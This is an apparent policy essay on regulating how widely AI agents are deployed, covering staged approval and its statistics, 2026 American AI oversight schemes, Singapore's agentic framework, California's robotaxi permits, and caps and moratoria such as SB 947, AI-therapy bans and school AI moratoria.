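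No plausible limit on total compute would keep agents from taking over lending, because lending decisions take so little compute that the limit would have to eliminate almost every other use first. Compute budgets make more sense for uses that need a lot of compute, such as fleets of agents that do AI research around the clock. For loans, custody cases or job applications, a regulator has to count the decisions themselves.

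## Staged approval by a public authority

A regulator that measures an AI agent's scale by the number of loan decisions it makes must also decide how fast that number may rise. Under staged approval, each increase depends on the results of the previous one. Drug companies already test new medicines this way, first on dozens of people, then hundreds, then thousands.

### The procedure

For a bank that wants agents to decide loan applications, the steps could be:

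1. Application: the bank states which decisions its agents will make, how many a day, with which model, and who is responsible.
2. Evidence: the bank submits tests on past applications and a plan for handing the work back to people.
3. Limited first stage: the agents decide up to 1,000 real applications a day.
4. Monitoring: inspectors check a random sample of decisions, follow up complaints and measure whatever harm the gate is meant to prevent.
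5. Decision: the authority lets the bank expand, holds it at its present size or withdraws permission.
6. Renewal: the bank periodically shows that the reasons for its permission still hold.

At each step, the designer has to decide who bears the burden of proof, what happens if the authority decides late, and whether permission expires. The table gives one workable set of choices.

| Step | Who has to prove what | If the authority misses its deadline | When permission lapses |
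|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The bank shows that its file is complete | The file counts as complete | After six months, if the bank has not started |
| Evidence | The bank shows that a small trial is reasonably safe | The trial may begin | When the bank changes the model |
| First stage | The bank shows that it is keeping to the limits | The bank stays at the trial's size | After 90 days, unless a decision is pending |
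| Monitoring | The authority shows cause for an emergency stop | The stop ends after 14 days | The duty to report never lapses |
| Decision | The bank justifies expansion, and the authority justifies withdrawal | The bank stays at its present size | After a year, if the bank has not expanded |
| Renewal | The bank shows that its record is still good | Permission continues for three months | The bank falls back to the previous stage |

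American drug law shows why the rule for missed deadlines should change between steps. A company may begin its first human trial, which puts a few dozen volunteers at risk, 30 days after filing its plans unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objects. But it may not sell the drug, which could put millions of patients at risk, until the FDA approves it, however late the agency is. If a missed deadline always counted as approval, banks could get permission by flooding the authority with paperwork. But if every step had to wait for approval, an understaffed authority could stop expansion without giving a reason.

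The authority is likely to be understaffed. If 1,000 lenders each go through four stages in a year, and each review takes 50 hours, it needs about 110 full-time examiners for lending alone. It could reduce the work by exempting small lenders, or by accepting one lender's results as evidence for others that use the same agent in the same way.

The threat of letting a permit lapse completely is weak once people depend on the service. If agents decide 80% of a country's loans and the banks have dismissed their loan officers, no authority will let every permit expire. A threat to return agents to the previous stage of approval is more credible, provided the banks still have enough staff to decide the loans that agents no longer would.

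Model updates could also keep a bank from ever reaching the second stage. This would happen if stages lasted 90 days, developers released a new model every three months, and every update sent the bank back to the first stage. The authority could instead let the bank run the new model on a small share of its cases while the old one handles the rest.

### How much a clean stage proves

The earlier rule of thumb, which statisticians call the rule of three, puts the error rate below about 3/*n* after *n* cases without a serious error. An agent with exactly that rate would have only about a 5% chance, (1 − 3/*n*)ⁿ, of handling all *n* cases without one. After 30,000 such cases, the authority can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 10,000. At a million cases a day, that still allows up to about 100 serious errors a day. The true number may be far lower, but 30,000 cases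 are too few to show that.

The same rule says how large the next step can be. If a stage lasts *T* days without a serious error, and the authority will tolerate *d* serious errors a day at the next size, then the agent's caseload can grow by a factor of

*d* × *T* / 3

With 30-day stages and a tolerance of one serious error a day, the factor is ten, whatever the size of the stage.

| Cases a day | Clean cases after 30 days | Error rate is probably below | Next permitted size |
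|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 a day |
| 10,000 | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 a day |
| 100,000 | 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 million a day |

On this schedule a bank could go from 1,000 cases a day to a million in 90 days, much faster than critics of approval might expect. To stay within one serious error a day at the final size, an agent needs an error rate of no more than 1 in a million. The test is strict, because even an agent with a rate of 1 in 10 million would have a 28% chance of making at least one serious error during the three stages. The authority can allow an error if it collects more cases. With one error, the upper limit on the rate is about 4.7/*n* instead of 3/*n*, so about 47,000 cases with one error give the same limit as 30,000 with none.

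When the evidence is unclear, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the standard allows one serious error in 10,000 cases, and the agent makes two in 30,000. The best estimate of its error rate is 1 in 15,000, which would pass, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 4,800 or as low as 1 in 85,000. Neither the bank nor the authority can prove whether the agent meets the standard, so whichever has the burden of proof loses.

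Repeated attempts weaken the test. An agent that falls just short of the standard has a 5% chance of a clean stage. If the bank may try ten times and discard the failures, its chance of at least one clean stage is 40%. The authority should therefore register each stage before it starts and count them all.

The result also depends on what share of errors the inspectors catch. If they catch only half, 30,000 cases with no detected errors show a rate below 1 in 5,000, not 1 in 10,000. In lending, some errors take years to appear, because nobody knows in the first month which approved borrowers will default. If the bank gives its agents only easy applications, the results are little guide to how they would handle hard ones, so the authority should have the cases assigned at random.

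### Effects that small stages miss

Even a longer trial can miss harms that appear only when a model is used more widely. In the earlier example of ten banks, the lasting harm to wrongly rejected applicants appeared only when all ten used the same model, so no number of extra cases at the first bank would have revealed it.

Some failures are too rare to show up reliably in a short stage. If an outage or a change in the economy causes every copy of an agent to fail about once in two years, a 90-day stage has roughly a 12% chance of including such a failure. Even if the stage did include one, people could handle 1,000 stranded applications by working late, which would hardly prepare the bank for a million.

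Correcting an agent's decisions also takes more work as their number grows. If 1% of applicants appeal and each appeal takes half an hour, 1,000 decisions a day produce ten appeals, which one employee can handle. A million decisions a day produce 10,000 appeals, which need 625 employees. People also change their behaviour as an agent is scaled up. For example, criminals have little reason to study an agent that handles a few hundred loans, but plenty of reason once it controls most of a country's lending.

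One partial remedy is to concentrate the trial in one region. In a country with 10 million loan applications a year, 30,000 cases spread nationwide are 0.3% of the total, too few to noticeably affect the market. In a region that receives 40,000 applications during the trial, they are 75%, enough for the authority to see whether rejected applicants find another lender and whether loan officers find other work. The people of that region would bear a risk for everyone else, so they should have a say in it and probably some compensation. They could still borrow elsewhere and look for jobs in a neighboring region, which they couldn't do if the whole country had changed.

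### The American schemes of 2026

In 2026, the United States came close to having an approval system for AI, though one almost entirely for new models. Neither the scheme in operation nor the main proposals would let a deployer expand in steps, with each step depending on the results of the previous one.

| Scheme | What it gates | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Capability, with a temporary limit on who gets access | In force, with its detailed rules still secret in October |
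| Amodei's testing proposal | Capability | A proposal from Anthropic's chief executive |
| Senate draft | Capability | Talks stalled in September |
| MONITOR Act | Capability | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Capability, including the pace of AI research | Discussion draft in Congress |
| Ban Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538) | Capability | A House bill, not law |
| Dartmouth proposal | Deployment in sensitive uses, but not its volume | A proposal by university fellows |

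#### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that the order gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber work. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners" that the developer and the government choose together, and later more widely.

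All of this is officially voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but the government's actions soon made that hard to believe. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on 12 June, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. The Brennan Center (2026) called the measure a chaotic ban on foreigners' use of Fable and a possible preview of how the administration would regulate AI. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

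Critics from more than one side of politics call this de facto licensing because a developer that ignores a voluntary request now knows what the government may do. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion in June and added that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew the requirements for approval. Some supporters of the order were also uneasy. In the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout praised the rejection of mandatory licensing but warned that voluntary review could become gatekeeping that favours established companies.

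The critics are mostly right about how the system worked that summer. Two leading developers restricted their models within a month of the order, and one waited for permission to lift the restriction. The government may have had good reasons, given what Mythos could do, and the Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might have acted similarly. But developers had no published standard to meet and no way to appeal, both of which normally come with a licence.

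CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released the framework it completed in August. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that it was still unpublished a month later, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that because the test is classified, developers may not know in advance whether their models will meet the threshold.

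The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, while federal agencies keep the final decision. The government would also publish criteria for trusted partners. These changes would add some delay but make favouritism harder. The Center for American Progress notes that, at present, the administration could in theory give one political party early access to a powerful model and refuse the other, without telling anyone.

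The release to trusted partners restricts how many people can use a model, as a limited first stage would, but its purpose is to let defenders repair their systems before attackers get the model, not to find out what happens as use grows. The order does not limit how many copies run after general release. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that the order still creates what a mandatory system would need, a government test for whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. A rule limiting scale would need a different basis, such as reliable counts of what deployed agents do.

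In December the White House went further and obtained commitments from the developers themselves. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The companies also have their own release stages and pauses, but the companies, rather than a public authority, decide on these.

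#### Amodei's aviation model

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes binding regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for risks in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could be government staff or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block a model with unacceptable risks or reverse its release. To prevent abuse, the blocking power would cover only those four areas and come with protections against political favouritism.

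The proposal is clearer than the executive order about what the government may block and why, but it borrows only part of the aviation system. The FAA certifies an aircraft's design, which is roughly what Amodei wants for models. It also certifies each airline, which must show that it has the pilots, maintenance and procedures for its operations. Amodei proposes no similar step for a bank that wants to run 10,000 copies of an approved model.

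This seems to be deliberate. Amodei worries that regulators will slow the beneficial uses of AI, citing drug candidates, which typically take seven to eight years to get through the FDA or its European counterpart. For job losses, the essay favours measures such as wage insurance and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, which would slow the spread of agents by changing its cost. A supporter of staged approval could reply that approval need not take seven years, since a bank on the schedule above could finish in three months if its results were good.

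#### The bills in Congress

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar spent part of 2026 negotiating a bill on the most advanced AI models. According to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026), developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it considered unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks.

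Court review answers one objection to the executive order, but it leaves open whether the government must prove that a model is dangerous or the developer must prove that it is safe. If the burden were on the government, a developer could benefit from withholding evidence. If it were on the developer, the court would face the same problem of rare errors as any other authority. Stan (2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*) reports that the negotiators disagreed over who should run the tests and had published no text by mid-September. Two weeks later the talks had stalled, and Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that a committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

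*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger bills from December, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would set up a full licensing system, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a formal version of what the administration already does, which supports the critics of the executive order. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the loosest of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

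The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. It would let the government's AI testing centre set limits on how fast capabilities grow and require a certain level of human oversight. These powers could prevent a company from handing all its AI research to agents, so the Act comes closest of the three bills to limiting how agents are used. But it concerns their use inside AI companies, and most of it would take effect only after 18 months.

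The Ban Superintelligence Act, H.R. 10538, combines its ban with a permit scheme. As its title suggests, it addresses how capable a system is, not how many ordinary agents banks or retailers run. Because the ban applies unless a permit is granted, the burden of proof falls on the applicant. Hashim and colleagues did not include it among the three serious bills of early December. Any of these bills not enacted by 3 January 2027 will expire with the present Congress, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

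#### Regulating deployment instead of development

Verma, Salha and colleagues, in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, propose an agency that would leave developers free to build what they like but require certification before anyone puts a system to use. The proposal, by leadership fellows at Dartmouth College, sorts uses into three tiers:

| Tier | Examples | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writing assistants, customer-service helpers | Tell users that they are dealing with AI, explain its limits, keep records |
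| 2 | Hiring, credit scoring, housing | Test for bias, pass an independent audit every year, leave final decisions under human oversight, allow appeals |
| 3 | Medical diagnosis, predictive policing, autonomous weapons | Pass a review by a board of experts and accept continuing oversight of users |

The board would include specialists in engineering, medicine, law, ethics and national security. The fellows say in one place that it would review every system before certification, and in another that it would review only those in the third tier. Reviewing every system would be far more work, because the first tier would include thousands of chatbots and scheduling tools.

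Of the American proposals, this one is the most useful for designing limits on scale, because it applies to the deployer and makes certification depend on a yearly audit. But the certificate covers a kind of use without limiting the amount. A bank could get one for an agent that decides 1,000 loans a day, then have the agent decide a million a day. Human oversight of final decisions would limit this indirectly, but only if the reviewers read each case. Adding a maximum number of decisions to each certificate would turn the scheme into staged approval with little extra administration. The tiers would also need to change, since customer-service agents are in the lightest one even though their spread could eliminate many more jobs than a diagnostic tool would.

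### What Singapore asks of deployers

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives deployers guidance on many of the steps in staged approval but leaves the decisions to them. It reached version 1.5 in May, after comments from more than 60 companies.

Before rollout, an organisation should assess what its agents can do, how much they decide for themselves and whether their actions are reversible. It should then restrict the agents' tools and access to other systems, give them identities that make their actions traceable, and divide responsibility clearly between its staff and its suppliers. People should approve high-stakes or irreversible actions. The organisation should also test whether agents finish tasks correctly, follow company policy and use their tools properly.

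IMDA recommends introducing agents gradually and monitoring them continuously, because nobody can anticipate every risk. It accepts that people cannot watch every agent's work at large scale, so it wants organisations to check whether human oversight still works, for example by tracking how often reviewers overrule an agent and how long they take to respond. These measures are also useful for deciding whether to approve the next stage. If reviewers overruled 4% of decisions in the first stage and 0.1% in the third, the agent may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped reading the decisions.

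The latest version also has more on managing changes, since a small change can have large effects in a complex system, and on how employees' loss of skills can threaten business continuity. A deployer that followed all this advice would have much of the evidence an authority needs. But the deployer still chooses the size of each stage and judges its own results. It will notice if agents lose it money, but it has less reason to stop when rejected customers or workers in other companies bear the losses. Singapore's framework therefore gates neither capability nor scale, although an authority could adopt most of it as conditions for a permit.

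### California's robotaxi permits

California's permit system for driverless taxis is the closest working precedent for staged approval. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may test its cars with a safety driver, then test them without one, then put them into regular service. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether the cars may carry passengers and whether the company may charge fares. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, went through these stages in San Francisco.

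| Date | Decision | Cruise's driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | The DMV allows tests without a driver | 5 |
| June 2022 | The commission allows fares from 10 pm to 6 am, at up to 30 miles per hour | Up to 30 in paid service |
| 10 August 2023 | The commission allows fares at all hours throughout the city | About 100 by day and 300 at night |
| 18 August 2023 | The DMV asks Cruise to halve its fleet while it investigates recent crashes | At most 50 by day and 150 at night |
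| 24 October 2023 | The DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits | None |

The fleet cut followed a collision with a fire engine, and the suspension followed an accident on 2 October. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The DMV declared the cars unsafe and said that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later admitted that a report it filed with federal investigators left out the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

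Staged approval limited how many people were exposed to these faults. When Cruise's problems became serious, it had a few hundred cars in the city instead of tens of thousands, and most residents did not depend on them. The DMV could halve the fleet within a day of a crash and remove it two months later without waiting for a new law. Cruise could still test with safety drivers, so the suspension returned it to an earlier stage instead of ending its work.

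But the commission's decision to allow expansion in August 2023 was a poor one. San Francisco's fire department had recorded about 55 cases that year in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency work. Companies had to report collisions, but not cases in which a car blocked a fire engine without touching it. The commission approved the expansion by three votes to one, and the dissenting commissioner wanted more information about these cases first. It set no limit on fleet size, so the companies went from restricted service to potentially unlimited growth in a single step. The next evening, about ten Cruise cars stopped together and blocked a street. Cruise blamed a mobile network overloaded by a music festival. Officials would have learned little about this risk from tests with five cars, because a tow truck can remove a single stranded car.

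The stages also could not have shown that Cruise's cars were less deadly than human drivers. The United States has about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a company would need about 240 million miles without a death to show that its cars do better, and Cruise had driven roughly 5 million without a driver. Officials had to rely on less serious events, such as minor crashes and blocked roads, which made it more important to count all of them. They also depended on the company for much of the evidence. A permit system can still work when an applicant's data contains some honest errors, but not when the applicant leaves out the worst part of an accident.

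Jobs were not a formal criterion in either authority's decision. The commission's goals for the programme are passenger safety, access for people with disabilities, better transport for disadvantaged communities and lower emissions. Taxi drivers could object at hearings, but a company did not have to show how its service would affect them. A company with a perfect safety record would have passed every stage of approval, even if it put every driver in the city out of work.

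California still uses the two-authority system, and Waymo, Google's sister company, is now its largest user, with about 1,000 cars in the San Francisco Bay Area by late 2025. A company generally needs new approval to operate in a different area, at higher speeds or in worse conditions. It doesn't need new approval just to add cars of a type the DMV has already approved, and California limits the number of cars mainly when something goes wrong.

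The state has since added more ways to respond. Under a law called AB 1777, police have been able since July 2026 to send a company a notice when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic rule, and emergency workers can order its fleet to stay out of an area. The DMV's rewrite of its rules, proposed in 2025, sets a minimum of 50,000 test miles for each testing stage of an ordinary car and lets officials restrict a company's fleet size, area or speed without suspending its whole permit.

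These powers would help in an emergency, but the number of cars can still create problems that the permits do not provide for. In December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could cross a junction with dead lights, but sometimes sent a request for a remote employee to confirm that it was safe. So many requests arrived at once that the employees fell behind, cars stopped in the road, and Waymo suspended its service. A fleet of 30 would probably have caused no noticeable disruption that evening. To catch this problem in advance, an authority could have required a drill before each large increase in the fleet, with every car requesting help at the same time.

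## Caps, excluded uses and moratoria

Staged approval lets a bank expand its use of agents if they do well, but a cap, an excluded use or a moratorium applies however well they do. Such limits can be justified when tests would miss the harm, or when people object to the use itself, as with custody decisions. A fixed limit also takes little work to enforce, since inspectors mostly have to count. But someone has to set the number or boundary with little evidence, and other industries have had mixed results doing this.

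### Six kinds of limit

| Limit | Example | Ground it serves best | How to set it | What would lift it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on number or share | Agents decide at most 60% of a country's loans | Power, irreversibility | From the share that people could take over in an emergency | A drill in which people take over more |
| Rate limit | A bank's agents decide at most 5,000 applications an hour | Control | From how long a fault takes to find | Faster detection |
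| Staffing ratio | One trained reviewer for every 3,200 decisions a day | Control | From how long a proper review takes | Reviewers catch nearly all the errors that inspectors plant |
| Reserved decision | A person decides whether to dismiss an employee | Control, consent | By defining what counts as deciding | A new law |
| Excluded sector | No AI therapists | Consent, work | By defining the sector | A new law |
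| Moratorium | No generative AI in classrooms for a year | Irreversibility, consent | From how long a useful study takes | The end date, unless someone renews it |

A regulator can calculate some of these figures instead of guessing. For the cap on agents' share, suppose every agent fails at once. If agents normally make a share *a* of the decisions, people make the remaining 1 − *a*. With overtime they can make *s* times as many, and a share *e* of all decisions cannot wait. People can cope if *s*(1 − *a*) is at least *e*, which means

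*a* ≤ 1 − *e*/*s*

If staff can handle 1.5 times their normal workload and 60% of applications cannot wait, the cap is 60%. If a drill shows that they can handle only 1.2 times, the cap falls to 50%.

Under a rate limit, the number of people a fault can affect is the hourly limit multiplied by the hours it takes to notice the fault. At 5,000 applications an hour and eight hours to notice, that is 40,000 people. A regulator who would accept only 10,000 could cut the limit to 1,250 an hour or require the bank to find faults within two hours. A rate limit can also protect jobs, by letting agents' share of an occupation's hours grow each year no faster than people leave the occupation. The staffing ratio in the table assumes 160 reviews a day, as in the earlier loan example, and a requirement that a person review one decision in 20.

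Caps on one company's market share have a precedent in American banking. Since 1994, federal law has stopped a bank from buying another across state lines if it would then hold more than 10% of the country's deposits. A bank may still pass 10% by attracting customers, and an exception for failing banks let JPMorgan Chase buy First Republic in 2023 although it was already over the limit. A cap on agents would need to specify in advance whether it covers growth without mergers and whether it exempts purchases of failing companies. If it covered only mergers, a lender could reach 50% of the market by having the cheapest agents.

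### Limits on AI already adopted

Governments have adopted several limits on AI for social reasons, but the main limits do not mention agents. The policy that does mention them, in the United Arab Emirates, is meant to increase their use.

| Policy | Kind of limit | Status in early December 2026 | Does it concern agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 947 | Reserved decision | Signed, and applies from 1 July 2027 | It does not name them but would cover many |
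| State laws on AI therapy | Excluded use | Enacted in seven states, by one count | Mainly chatbots |
| New York City schools | Moratorium for younger students, caps for older ones | In force for the 2026–27 school year | Generative AI in general |
| Los Angeles schools | Moratorium | In force for one year | Generative AI in general |
| UAE public services | None: a target of 50% | Announced, with two years to reach it | Yes |

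#### Automated management

California's SB 947 was signed on 30 September 2026. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not discipline or dismiss someone solely on the basis of an automated system. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the result, for instance by checking it against the employee's work, a manager's evaluation or interviews with witnesses. If that person cannot corroborate the result, the employer may not use it. The employer must also give the employee a written notice with a human contact, and the employee can ask for a description of the data about them that the system used.

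The law covers AI or statistical systems whose scores, classifications or recommendations help or replace human judgment and materially affect people. An agent that recommends a dismissal would almost certainly count. The duty to corroborate applies only when an employer relies "primarily" on the system, so an employer can avoid it by giving the system slightly less weight. The law partly deals with this by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that an automated system played a part, the employer must show either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

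SB 947 does not limit how many people an employer may dismiss with an agent's help or set a minimum time for the review, so one manager could corroborate 160 dismissals a day. The penalty is $500 per violation, which a large company may find cheaper than a careful review. The drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators weakened the bill, probably to avoid another veto. They removed workers' right to sue for damages and replaced access to 12 months of their data with a description of it. Governor Gavin Newsom rejected a similar bill in October 2025 as overly broad, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025).

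Unusually, a union can waive SB 947 in a collective agreement if the agreement sets pay and conditions and protects workers from algorithmic management. The people the limit protects can therefore lift it in exchange for something they prefer, which fits an ethical case based on consent better than a regulator's decision would.

Newsom signed three other workplace laws the same day. One of them, SB 951, requires employers to disclose in their advance notices of mass layoffs when AI or other automation wholly or substantially caused the job losses. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed both Senate bills because of compliance costs and potential penalties. SB 951 sets no limits itself, but its notices could provide better evidence for a later limit than the voluntary announcements behind Goldman's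 layoff count, if employers are honest about the cause.

Some other new laws reserve whole jobs or tasks for humans. *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) describes one that stops California State University from replacing its faculty with AI and another that requires public school employees to be human. California also bars lawyers from handing core work such as drafting briefs to AI, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026). Idaho requires that no AI "replaces or eliminates a human teacher", as News From The States reports. These rules come closer to a limit on scale than SB 947 does, since they protect the jobs themselves. But a university that may not replace a professor with AI may still be able to leave the post empty when the professor retires, which could have much the same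 result more slowly.

#### AI therapy

In August 2025, Illinois prohibited anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it (DLA Piper, 2025). Nevada passed a similar law that year. Five more states followed in 2026, mostly through their existing power to license professionals (Becker's Behavioral Health, *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*, 2026). Colorado's law took effect on 12 August. Licensing is a convenient basis for excluding AI because states already define the work and have officials who enforce the rules.

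*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) also lists Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Tennessee is a doubtful inclusion, because MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* describes its law as a ban on chatbots that present themselves as qualified mental health professionals. A company could comply by changing how its chatbot introduces itself. Other states set conditions instead. Lopopolo (2026) reports that Utah makes chatbots disclose that they are AI and protect users' data, while New York requires them to detect users who may harm themselves. California's SB 903, which would ban advertising chatbots as therapy, was still a bill in August (Ibarra, 2026, *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice*).

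Illinois gave two reasons for its law restricting therapy to licensed professionals. MindSite News' *AI Therapy for Mental Health Banned in Illinois* (2025) quotes a press release in which the state promised to protect patients from unqualified products and to protect therapists' jobs. These aims could eventually conflict. If a good trial found that an AI system treated mild anxiety as well as a therapist did, that would be a reason to lift a limit meant to protect patients, but to keep one meant to protect jobs. Popular Science's *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots* quotes the bill's sponsor, Bob Morgan, as saying that it was "pausing the unchecked expansion of AI". But a pause needs an end date or a condition for ending it, and the law's standing restriction has neither.

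The exclusion applies to what companies offer, so people can still describe their problems to a general-purpose chatbot. The law may therefore push some of them from products built for therapy to products that weren't. It also does nothing for people who cannot find or afford a therapist. The laws may still be justified, but to judge them, a legislature should measure how many people switched and what happened to them.

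#### The school moratoria

New York City's school policy contains nearly every kind of limit in the table. The NYC Mayor's Office announced it on 2 September 2026 in *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*. For one school year, almost 600,000 children, from two-year-olds to eighth graders, may not use generative AI in class. At most 50,000 high-school students may take part in five pilots, in no more than five classes per school. Each tool also has its own limit on use, such as 15 minutes a week for Quill, a close-reading tool, and 20 for Edia, a mathematics coach. The policy makes exceptions for students with disabilities, multilingual learners and career programmes such as computer science.

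The city also reserves some decisions for staff. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* forbids using AI to grade, monitor behaviour or decide on placement, promotion and graduation, and allows only qualified staff to provide counselling. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons, so the limit mainly protects children's learning and their contact with people.

Los Angeles announced a one-year moratorium a few hours later. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that it covers generative AI on district devices for all of the district's roughly 378,000 students. District officials made the decision, and LAist's *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (2026) reports that it surprised the school board. A committee will recommend a longer-term policy to the board by the end of the school year, according to K-12 Dive.

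The evidence for either side is thin. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) notes that some studies have found that personalised AI tutors improve learning, while others have linked AI-assisted essays to weaker critical thinking. A year's pause to find out more is reasonable, but New York may not learn much from its pilots. A panel of students, parents, teachers, officials and experts will deliver its recommendations in April 2027. By then, a student who uses Quill for 15 minutes a week will have used it for at most about seven hours, and an effect on reading would be hard to detect after so little use. The published policy also doesn't specify what result would end the moratorium. The AI Moratorium Coalition, a group of teachers, students and parents who campaigned for the ban, complains that the policy lacks metrics for evaluating the tools.

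Both districts have blocked ChatGPT before, Los Angeles in December 2022 and New York in January 2023. By May 2023 New York's chancellor wanted to embrace it, and by August Los Angeles was considering a looser policy. Those bans were easy to drop because few people had organised to defend them, but more people are organised to defend restrictions now. Chicago may go further than either city. About half of its school board candidates signed a pledge for a three-year moratorium before the November election, according to News From The States.

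A moratorium on an AI feature is harder to enforce when buyers cannot easily get the product without it, and software companies keep adding generative AI to ordinary products. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, an Education Week article (Klein, 2026), gives the examples of presentation software, translation tools and Google Search. Los Angeles told students not to interact with the AI summaries above their search results, but students can hardly avoid reading them. Kelly Clancy, who leads a parents' group in New York, replies that calling AI unavoidable is a lazy argument, and that restrictions can make companies remove the worst features. Two large districts have some bargaining power, but Google has more. *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?* (Yu, 2026) reports that Google said in November that schools could not use its search engine unless they opted in to AI, and that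 Los Angeles was reviewing the announcement.

#### The Emirati target

The United Arab Emirates wants agentic AI to handle 50% of its government sectors, operations and services within two years. Open Innovation AI's *Building a Sovereign Agentic Workforce* (2026) estimates that this would take hundreds of millions of agents, and possibly more than a billion, in a country of 10 to 13 million people. The estimate includes dozens of small agents for each government employee. The company sells software for running agents, so it has an interest in a high estimate.

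The target is as hard to measure as a cap, but it creates the opposite incentive. It counts services rather than decisions, so a ministry could reach 50% by automating the simplest 50 of its 100 forms while people still did most of the work. A ministry at 45% would count as behind schedule even if its human service was excellent. Open Innovation AI itself argues that models which comply with policy 94% or 97% of the time are not good enough for critical services. An official who accepts this will sometimes have to choose between meeting that standard and meeting the two-year deadline. A supporter of the target could say that the UAE will learn sooner what agents are good for, and that other countries could learn from its results if it published them.

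### Evidence from other trades

No government has capped AI agents for long enough for anyone to study the result. The closest evidence comes from government limits on vehicles, scooters or hospital beds, where researchers or officials could later see what happened to prices, service and the problem the limits were meant to address.

#### Ride-hail vehicles in New York City

In August 2018, New York City stopped issuing most new licences for ride-hail vehicles for a year, with an exception for cars that could carry wheelchairs. The number of for-hire vehicles had grown from about 63,000 in 2015 to more than 100,000, and the city blamed them for slower traffic and falling driver pay. Officials froze the number roughly where it was, without working out the ideal number.

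The freeze slowed the growth in cars but did not noticeably speed up traffic. Companies could still carry more passengers by keeping each car busier, much as a bank under a cap on agents could give each one more applications to process. Trips kept rising into early 2019, and average speeds in central Manhattan stayed at around seven miles an hour.

Drivers' pay rose mainly because of a different city rule, which from February 2019 required the large companies to pay the equivalent of at least $17.22 an hour after expenses. Economists James Parrott and Michael Reich had estimated that 85% of drivers were earning less. That same month, New York State began charging $2.75 for ride-hail trips in much of Manhattan, so it is hard to say how much of any later rise in fares came from the cap.

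The cap made existing licences more valuable. Drivers who had none often rented a licensed car for hundreds of dollars a week. In October 2023 the city began to accept unlimited applications for electric cars, partly so that these drivers could stop renting. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which feared that more cars would reduce drivers' incomes, went to court, and the city closed applications in November, more than five years after the one-year pause began.

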